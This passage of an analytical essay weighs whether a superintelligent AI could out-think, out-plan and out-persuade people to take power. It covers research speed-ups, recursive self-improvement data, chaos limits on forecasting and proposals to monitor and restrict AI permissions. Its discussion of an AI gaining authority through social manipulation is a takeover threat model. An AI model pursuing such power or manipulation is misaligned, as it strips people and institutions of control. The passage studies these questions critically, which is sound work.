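The evidence on executives supports Chollet's view that much more than IQ decides who gets power. But the Swedish conscription test covers only reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A machine with the superpowers Bostrom lists would also have abilities that the test leaves out, such as persuasion and strategy, and perhaps some that the psychologists were looking for in their interviews. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he imagines a mind that surpasses every human cognitive talent "and not just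 the mathy parts".

### Extrapolating to a mind outside the human range

If ability and attainment have a correlation of 0.4, towards the upper end of the range that Brown and colleagues found, a person's expected attainment is 0.4 times their ability, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone four standard deviations above average in ability, about one person in 30,000, would therefore be expected to be 1.6 standard deviations above average in attainment. That is better than about 95 per cent of people, but in a country of ten million, about half a million others would do at least as well.

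Individuals vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92. If both quantities follow bell curves, about 6 per cent of people with this ability will end up more than three standard deviations above average in attainment, compared with roughly 0.05 per cent of people with average ability. Exceptional ability therefore makes attainment at that level more than a hundred times as likely, but about 94 per cent of exceptionally able people do not reach it, and these are the people Chollet noticed.

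The formula can also be used to estimate ability from attainment. People in the top 1 per cent for attainment are on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so their ability should average about 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, close to the level that Keuschnigg and colleagues found among top earners. A moderate correlation is therefore enough to explain why top earners' ability scores are so modest, but not why the Swedish curve flattens.

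For a machine 100 standard deviations above the human average, if such a thing means anything, the formula gives an expected attainment of 40 standard deviations above average. That number is not credible, because the correlation describes people who each have one body, one career and rivals much like themselves. Beyond the range of the data, the line might flatten or turn sharply upwards, and more data on Swedish conscripts could not show which. This is as much a problem for people who expect the machine to be powerful as for those who don't.

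The formula also describes only one person's career, whereas software can run as many copies at once. If each of 100 copies had an independent 6 per cent chance of exceptional success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because identical copies would tend to make the same mistakes. A system that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could also do the thinking of a 40-year career in about two weeks, but it could not speed up meetings, elections and building work to match.

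### Newton, Einstein and the narrow range of human brains

Aaronson answered Chollet's claim about exceptional people by asking, in a reply MIRI quotes, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These are good counterexamples to the idea that extreme intelligence solves no great problems. But none of the three took over the world, and they are much stronger evidence that intelligence helps with technology research than that it helps with strategizing or social manipulation. The same is true of the fast Einstein in Aaronson's later example.

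Yudkowsky thinks even these three reveal little about AI, because human brains are so alike. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's, or 10,000 times as fast. He also argues from genetics that Einstein could not have had much complex mental machinery that other people lack. Suppose a new ability needs ten inherited parts, each carried by half the population. If people inherit the parts independently, about one person in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) has all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour any of the parts strongly. Complex abilities therefore become established only when nearly everyone has nearly all the parts, and people differ mainly in small adjustments and missing parts.

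If this is right, Chollet is extrapolating a very long way from clever people to superhuman machines. Yudkowsky adds that the evidence fits both sides. Von Neumann might have been no more impressive than he was even in a world where a mind a hundred times larger than his and a million times faster could do almost anything. But this means Yudkowsky cannot draw support from human genius either, so he relies on games and on the comparison between people and chimpanzees.

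### AlphaGo Zero and Kasparov's game against the crowd

No person, however gifted, could have learned Go alone and then beaten professionals. Go masters learn from other players and from a huge record of past games, so Go seemed a good example of what Chollet calls externalised intelligence. The original AlphaGo also started from that record, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play without it. Yudkowsky concludes that we cannot judge what a machine can achieve from the best human performance, and that a single system can make more progress on a problem than a whole civilisation has.

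Go disproves the claim that this can never happen. Whether it could happen in politics or war depends on whether they share the features that made Go easy to practise. Go's fixed rules gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect simulator, and every game produced a clear winner. Both players saw the whole board and took turns. An officer planning a coup has no simulator of the colleagues whose loyalty he needs, cannot see what they are planning, and may get only one attempt. Some of the skills Bostrom lists are closer to Go. A hacker, for example, can often rehearse on a private copy of the program he wants to attack.

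Yudkowsky thinks the difference is one of degree. He says human civilisation also learned by a kind of self-play, since no aliens taught it, and he sees no strong reason why a machine could not learn scientific investigation the same way. But civilisation needed thousands of years of practice in the real world. A machine could learn much faster only where it had a simulation good enough to replace the real world, or needed far fewer trials than people did.

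Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that defeating a thousand people does not take a thousand times the processing power of one brain, because people exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing, and often combine their efforts badly.

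Kasparov's win over the crowd is good evidence about work that people cannot easily divide, such as choosing a chess move, where a thousand mediocre suggestions do not add up to a brilliant one. But a thousand workers achieve far more than one at growing food, patrolling a coast or building aircraft. The rules of chess also gave Kasparov as many pieces as the crowd. If each of his opponents had brought an extra pawn, he would have lost. A machine trying to overpower several states would start with fewer resources than they have, unless it had already acquired an army or an industry. Copies of an AI might coordinate better than the crowd did, but they would still have fewer resources than the states.

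### Large populations and diminishing returns

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet about individuals but not about civilisation. He wrote on his blog that some people have had a profound influence on history, though typically not through intelligence alone. He cited William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and later worked in minor clerical jobs. Barak expected that some algorithm would soon have an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, but did not think this very important.

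He did think that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it was larger and faster than the real one. If so, the number and speed of minds could matter more than how clever each one is, and IQ studies measure neither. Barak also disputed Chollet's claim that science advances at a roughly constant rate, arguing that it accelerates because each advance helps to produce the next, as when physicists use computer simulations. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that progress has been steady in recent decades, but he blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to find inside a single AI.

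The political writer Richard Hanania has argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns, which he sees as a reason to worry less about AI. In a later exchange with Pinker, he suggested that arguments over the *g* factor had led people to picture intelligence as a single scale that covers all species and machines. The figures on executives' pay and on inventors show no diminishing returns among people, at least up to the top 1 per cent. On a single task, however, returns must eventually diminish, since a planner who already makes the right decision 95 per cent of the time, for example, has little left to gain.

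Small gains at each step can still add up over a long plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan has ten steps and fails if any step fails, and that each improvement in the planner halves the failure rate per step, from 40 per cent to 20, then 10, then 5. Each improvement lowers that rate by less than the one before, first by 20 percentage points, then 10, then 5. But the chance that the whole plan works rises from under 1 per cent to 11, then 35, then 60.

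This only works if better planning can keep reducing failures, but some failures come from chance or from opponents who change their minds. If every step had at least a 20 per cent chance of failing whatever the planner did, even a perfect planner would complete the plan at most 11 per cent of the time.

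## How far thinking can replace experiments and construction

Two of the skills on Bostrom's list, technology research and intelligence amplification, depend heavily on the speed premise. A machine might design a drug or a computer chip in a minute, but somebody still has to test the drug and manufacture the chip. If that takes years, rivals have years to respond. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back.

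### Kelly's case against thinkism

In *Thinkism*, Kelly criticises a story that he thinks confuses intelligence with work. In the story, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out protein folding within hours and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly says that if people recognised the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, "not much" would happen the next day.

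Kelly's main example is ageing. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the biology published so far and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Researchers have to produce it by experiments, which can go no faster than a cell's metabolism, so results take days, months or years. The obstacle in particle physics is construction. Kelly writes that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

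Kelly argued in 2017 that computer simulation does not remove the wait for experiments, because a simulation runs faster than its subject only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. Researchers also have to check a model against the real thing, which takes as long as the real process does.

Kelly expects simulations to help researchers discard unpromising ideas and AI to speed up discovery significantly, partly by asking questions no human would ask. He denies only that progress would be instant. Bostrom's argument could still hold, because a lead of a few months is enough in his own example. A machine that made research ten times faster would be consistent with Kelly's account and might still outpace every rival.

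### The chip factory

Kelly applies the same objection to machines that improve themselves. He says that inventing a new kind of mind takes experiments, data and trial and error as well as intelligence. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, makes the point about hardware in a passage Pinker quotes in Popular Science. In Naam's example, a superintelligent AI instantly designs a faster microprocessor for itself, but then has to get it made. The factory needs a great deal of energy, materials from all over the world, and rooms with airlocks and filters. People must acquire, transport, install and test all of this. Pinker adds that without human cooperation the AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

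Some of the knowledge inside such factories is not written down. In Noahpinion, Smith gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. No one at Zeiss could fully explain how the company does it, because the skill consists of many small tricks that different employees use, often without noticing. An AI that had read every document in existence would not know them. Smith thinks AI could learn such tricks by watching workers through cameras and sensors and suggesting small changes to try. That would shorten the learning, but the trials would still take place on a factory floor.

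The chip factory objection applies less strongly to improvements in software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the early language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year, without better chips. But they note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in computing power. Researchers test new algorithms by running them, so a shortage of chips limits how many they can try.

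### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, helps clarify the disagreement. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and let *s* be how many times faster a machine thinks. If the machine takes over the thinking, that share shrinks to *f*/*s*, while the rest of the project, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. The project therefore runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster.

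| Share of thinking (*f*) | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In a ten-year project that is half thinking and half laboratory work, thinking a thousand times faster would cut the five years of thinking to less than two days, but the five years in the laboratory would remain. Thinking a million times faster would save less than two more days. If 99 per cent of the project were thinking, the thousandfold speed-up would cut the whole project to about six weeks. So Kelly and his opponents could agree about how fast machines will think and still disagree about how much sooner projects would finish, because they assume different values of *f*.

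In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster inside a virtual world, where they have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that AI might then progress 50 times faster. In the formula, this makes *f* about 98 per cent.

He also considers the reverse case, in which ordinary researchers get processors 1,000 times faster, and guesses that progress would speed up by a factor of five at most. If the true figure were close to five, waiting for computers would take up 80 per cent of the time, which cannot be added to the 98 per cent for thinking without going far over 100. Both guesses can be right only if researchers change how they work. Yudkowsky expects sped-up researchers to do this by choosing less ambitious experiments that finish sooner and need less computing power. The share of time spent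 thinking is therefore not fixed for a given field. When thinking becomes faster, people can do more of it to avoid slow experiments, though Yudkowsky offers no measurements of how far this would go.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimates that automating their work would make progress two to 20 times faster. If the automated thinking took no time, this would mean that *f*, the share of time spent thinking, is between 50 and 95 per cent. Even AI researchers evidently disagree widely about how much of their work is waiting.

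### Fewer, faster and simultaneous experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs the same experiments however good the thinking is. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, disputes this. It proposes that an AI could run experiments faster, on a smaller scale and many at once, and could choose better ones. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover.

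Better choices can save that much in some problems. Suppose one of a machine's 1,024 parts is faulty. Someone who tests the parts singly will need about 500 tests on average. Someone who can test half the parts together, then half of whichever half contains the fault, and so on, will need exactly ten. No amount of intelligence can reduce the average below ten if every part is equally likely to be faulty, because each test has only two possible results and it takes ten of them to tell 1,024 cases apart.

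If better thinking also cuts the time for experiments by a factor *k*, the overall speed-up becomes 1/((1 − *f*)/*k* + *f*/*s*). For the project that is half thinking, if thinking is 1,000 times faster, a *k* of 10 raises the speed-up from 2 to about 20, and a *k* of 100 raises it to about 180. So *k* is at least as important as the speed of thought, and nobody has a general estimate of *k*.

*Think Twice* supports its optimism with cases in which people had what they needed for a discovery long before anyone made it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical device from about 100 BC, had some 30 interlocking bronze gears, and nobody is known to have built anything as complex for another 1,400 years. People may have lacked the insight, though *Think Twice* concedes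 that the Greek world may have been too small or unstable to sustain such work.

Its evidence that a clever mind needs little data is less convincing. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information. This was enough because they already knew what Napoleon looked like. Kelly argues that we lack such prior knowledge for problems like ageing.

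Automation already allows laboratories to do many experiments at once. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Running experiments in parallel saves less time when some of them depend on the results of others. A thousand month-long experiments would take 83 years if done one after another and one month if done all at once. If they have to be done in ten rounds, each designed from the results of the last, they would take ten months. Adding patients does not shorten a trial that has to follow them for 20 years.

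The Second World War suggests how much effort alone can speed up innovation. According to *Think Twice*, radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers appeared within six years, and innovation ran perhaps three to four times as fast as before the war. The figure is a guess, and some of these technologies were well under way before 1939. The wartime advances also required an enormous amount of construction, since the Manhattan Project had to build whole industrial plants to produce material for its bombs. An AI would need comparable plants, and people to run them, to repeat the feat.

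### What simulations can leave out

Kelly is right that every fast simulation omits something, but the omission may do no harm. Engineers can design a large bridge by calculation, without modelling its atoms or building trial bridges that collapse. *Think Twice* predicts that a superintelligence would extend this method to more and more of the world. After checking a model against reality once, it could run the model as fast as its computers allowed. But in a new field, only experiments can show which details are safe to omit.

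Computers have made great progress on protein folding, which appears in the story Kelly attacked. Naam also used it as his example in a 2014 essay, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, which argued from computational complexity that rapid self-improvement was unlikely. Gwern points readers to AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from a large collection that laboratories had determined by experiment over decades. It does not attempt an exact simulation, which may indeed be hopelessly slow. It can now save a biologist months of work on a single protein, but building it depended on biologists having already done such work many thousands of times.

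In another reply to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

Some systems are hard to predict even when people understand their laws. Smith cites chaos as a reason intelligence might have diminishing returns. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more days of useful prediction. A smarter forecaster who uses the same measurements may gain even less.

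### Mathematics and laboratory work in 2026

Mathematics is about as close to pure thinking as any field, and AI has made major progress in it. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) mentions OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that results without such a check could contain errors.

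Naam explains that AI progresses so fast in what he calls highly verifiable domains, such as formal mathematics, chess and parts of programming, because a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly. It doesn't have to wait for people or the physical world. He thinks narrow superintelligence already exists in games and is arriving in formal mathematics, but sees no reason to expect that it will lead to superhuman judgement everywhere else.

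Experiments in biology require someone to handle the cells. In a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. There was no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the whole series. The models dated from mid-2025, so later ones might do better. The trial tested whether AI can teach beginners practical skills, which matters for an AI that needs people to do its laboratory work, but it provides little evidence of how far an AI could reduce the number of experiments.

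A more advanced case is in dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in The New York Times. If the group's account is right, years of human research came before the AI's contribution, and the episode fits Kelly's view of science better than the view he attacked. We still would not know how many further years of research the AI saved.

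Smith also notes that AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, while American productivity growth has been good but not amazing. He quotes the writer Clifford Sosin, who thinks a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". This is a fair description of biology. It is too strong for mathematics, where reasoning alone produces new theorems, though a proof about fluid flow does not by itself produce a better aircraft.

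### How much AI research machines already do

AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but a large training run can still take weeks and use a great many chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research closely resembles mathematics. Smith quotes him in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) as saying that both fields reward enormous persistence in gathering many easy gains. Patel notes that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects a similarly sudden change in AI research.

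The companies' own figures show rapid automation under human direction. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August. The figure for March was 1 per cent, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and humans still supervised the work that Claude "led". Naam points out that the same chart shows no cases of AI completing research and development tasks autonomously.

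Naam considers OpenAI's data more revealing. On internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, a length that hardly changed over the first seven months of 2026. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of about three hours. The models and tasks differ, as he acknowledges, but a twelvefold gap is a good reason not to read benchmark results as forecasts of what AI can do in a real laboratory. A company can also gain a lot from a system that needs frequent correction, if correcting it takes less time than doing the work.

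### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Research that has sped up will not necessarily keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure each link in the feedback loop from AI progress to further progress by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent.

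Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, with elasticity *a*. They also make AI more capable, with elasticity *c*, and more capable AI finds improvements faster, with elasticity *b*. The total effect on the pace of improvement is *a* + *bc*, and progress accelerates by itself only if this exceeds 1. The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage, so if algorithms become twice as efficient but researchers improve them less than twice as fast, the percentage gain each year shrinks.

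With illustrative values of *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the total is 0.8 and progress slows down. If AI became more useful to researchers and *b* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up. Progress can therefore go from slowing down to speeding up without any breakthrough, and slow down again if data, chips or human judgement become scarce.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Productivity would have to double over five points, which Epoch AI treats as roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, but at 9 per cent a point it rises by only about 54 per cent. They call this a rough calculation and think the gain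 per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam also concludes that the loop is too weak, but by a much larger margin. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 15 per cent is less than double 9 per cent. The size of this disagreement shows why both he and Cunningham and colleagues want better data from the companies. Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that if AI automated AI research, feedback could overcome the diminishing returns.

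Even a self-improvement loop strong enough to sustain itself takes calendar time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results, during which people or machines must train, evaluate and deploy the next system. If each cycle doubled the pace of research, the pace would rise fourfold in a year with six-month cycles and about 4,000-fold with one-month cycles. An AI company's rivals could monitor progress with six-month cycles, but would have little time to respond with one-month cycles.

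### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

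Staff who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive. If that were accurate, and AI had caused all of the 1.9-fold acceleration, Amdahl's law would imply that AI had sped up only about 52 per cent of the work. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and one person's gain need not speed up the whole company. The gap between 12 and 1.9 could come from bottlenecks, exaggeration or both.

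A doubled pace also falls short of what Cunningham and colleagues mean by self-sustaining acceleration. The result did not require Anthropic's computing power to grow faster than usual, but that power was not held constant. METR's estimate applies to "well specified tasks", a phrase quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Such tasks are easy to check, so the index may overstate progress on messier ones. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

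METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against Naam's expectation that diminishing returns will hold progress back, but METR was not confident in its conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but he lists bottlenecks among the things that could prove it wrong. In a 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others warn of an intelligence explosion but, according to InfoCom, accept that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing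 returns could prevent one.

Even a self-sustaining loop might produce a system that was extremely good at AI research and much less good at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy, and they note that the first could accelerate without the second. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a 2026 essay, argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that slow, difficult interaction with the real world is the only source. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, because it learned by playing against itself. But a data centre contains no patients, voters or enemy generals, so a system can learn about them only from records of past behaviour or by dealing with living people at the speed they respond.

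## Strategy and persuasion against people who can resist

Two of Bostrom's six superpowers, strategizing and social manipulation, are skills at dealing with people. A general or a board of directors may change plans on learning what an opponent wants, whereas a protein folds the same way whoever studies it. These two skills are therefore a direct test of the competition premise, the claim that people and institutions cannot match or stop the leading system.

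### Skill and authority

Being good at a task does not give anyone the authority to carry it out. An adviser may understand public finance far better than the minister she works for, but officials will implement the minister's budget, not hers. Voters and parliament gave the minister that authority and can take it away. Other people also control much else that an ambitious actor needs. Banks can freeze its money, and allies who no longer trust it can leave.

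In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change one's environment). They complain that writers on superintelligence blur the two by talking about "intelligence". Many of those writers assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining power, for example by monitoring them and giving each one only the permissions its task requires. They do not expect AI's effects to be small, since they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

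One critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. People also may not want to withhold power for long. Earlier machines took over physical work and left planning to people. If a company hands its planning to an AI and prospers, its competitors will be tempted to do the same, and the AI will gain authority without deceiving anyone.

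Social manipulation is skill at getting people to hand over authority, money and trust, so the objection that skill is different from authority does not by itself refute Bostrom's argument. A good enough persuader could use that skill to gain power. The objection works only if there are limits to how far a machine can out-plan and out-persuade people who have reasons to refuse.

### Barak and Edelman on long-range plans

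In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including hacking and marketing. But they doubt that it could win control through "three-dimensional chess", meaning strategies too deep for people to follow.

Barak and Edelman classify work by how soon anyone can judge the result. A short-term AI produces work that can be judged early, such as a bridge design, which other engineers can assess before anyone builds the bridge. A long-term AI makes and pursues plans that take years and involve many people, such as a national strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until the country has tried it. People will have short-term AI to help them, so the contest that matters is between a long-term AI and people with that help. For an AI to take over, they argue, long-term systems must be so much more useful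 that any country or company without them falls badly behind.

They give several reasons to doubt this. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so a system that discovers a good plan could explain it to a simpler checker. Undergraduates, for example, learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. Long plans are also hard to learn by trial and error. If every step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 60 per cent of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6 per cent of hundred-step attempts do, so the learner rarely sees a success. A company also cannot return to an earlier point and try a different decision, the way a chess program can try a different move.

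Barak and Edelman illustrate the difference with two ways of using AI to run a firm. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors could then check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive might have a strategy that can't be explained briefly and works only if the firm follows it to the end. They think sensible directors would refuse to trust it blindly. They also cite Swedish test scores, which are higher for doctors than for the higher-paid mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

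Directors might still come to trust a system they did not understand if its earlier advice had kept proving right. One reader of the essay objected that scientists also make long-term plans, since the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a route to the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. This makes the two kinds of AI harder to distinguish, because a system useful enough to run a research programme would already be planning years ahead. Another reader noted that an AI needs only one deep strategy that works.

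The essay's remarks on training are now dated. By 2022, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train models that can work through software tasks that take a person hours, though that is still far short of the years that Barak and Edelman had in mind.

### How quickly foresight runs out

Barak and Edelman's main argument against long-range strategy is that the world is chaotic. Sophisticated weather models are much better than simple ones at forecasting a few days ahead, but the margin shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until no model does better than the seasonal average. They think business and politics are similar.

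If the error in a forecast of a political crisis doubles every week, the arithmetic is the same as for the chaotic systems that Noah Smith cites, with weeks in place of days. A forecast that starts with an error of *e* and becomes useless once the error reaches *E* stays useful for log₂(*E*/*e*) weeks, which is about ten weeks if *e* is a thousandth of *E*. A rival whose initial measurements are a thousand times more accurate gets about 20 weeks, and one whose measurements are a million times more accurate gets about 30.

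Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, describes a related limit on any method of forecasting. Under a standard scoring rule, a forecaster's expected loss is the uncertainty that remains given the available information, plus a penalty for using that information badly. Better reasoning can remove only the penalty. If the evidence justifies 95 per cent confidence that an event will happen, an ideal forecaster improves on someone who always says 50 per cent by about 0.49 units (using natural logarithms). For a more distant event, where the evidence justifies only 55 per cent confidence, the improvement is 0.005 units, about a hundredth as much. However, a system that reads more or spies better would have more information, and so would face a less restrictive limit.

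The doubling model fits best when tiny, unmeasured differences grow quickly and the forecaster cannot intervene, and worst when the important quantities change slowly, as with the number of 40-year-olds a country will have in ten years. Most politics falls in between. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but says nobody yet knows where it is. Even where the model fits, ten extra weeks of foresight could decide a war.

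The model fails most clearly when an actor can shape events. A government doesn't need to predict whether a bank will survive the month if it can rescue the bank. Even in a chaotic system where errors double every week, an actor who notices and halves them every week can stop them from growing, just as a cyclist stays upright without predicting gusts of wind. But the government needs money and legal authority to rescue the bank, and a newly created AI would first have to obtain such means of control from other people. Repeated interventions also give opponents more chances to notice what the AI is doing.

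Short-range foresight might supply some of the money. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks, and none of the bets required forecasting far ahead. But it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical system would earn. FutureSearch, a start-up that bets with its own AI, had gained 6 per cent since June on a portfolio of $100,000. Returns must also shrink as the stakes grow, because someone has to be willing to take the other side of every bet.

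### AI in forecasting tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus has been testing AI against trained people, whom Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it to outperform by much. It compares a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average scores per question:

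| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. If the professionals gave that outcome 60 per cent, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49 per cent, and −0.26 means they gave it 59.8 per cent. The summer difference was far from statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

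Other comparisons also show rough equality. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warned that its method of extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticised the comparison because the superforecasters had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

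Dominus (2026) raised a different problem. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction market price, which is itself a forecast. By August 2026, no human or machine forecaster on the benchmark had reliably beaten that price once the results were adjusted for the number of forecasters tested. The best systems had learned to match what a crowd of traders already knew, which is useful but gives the traders no new information.

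In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only four months.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with trained forecasters but not clearly overtaken them. Both could be close to a ceiling, or AI could be passing through the human level on its way up, and the scores so far would look the same in either case. Among people, at least, skill extends foresight considerably. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

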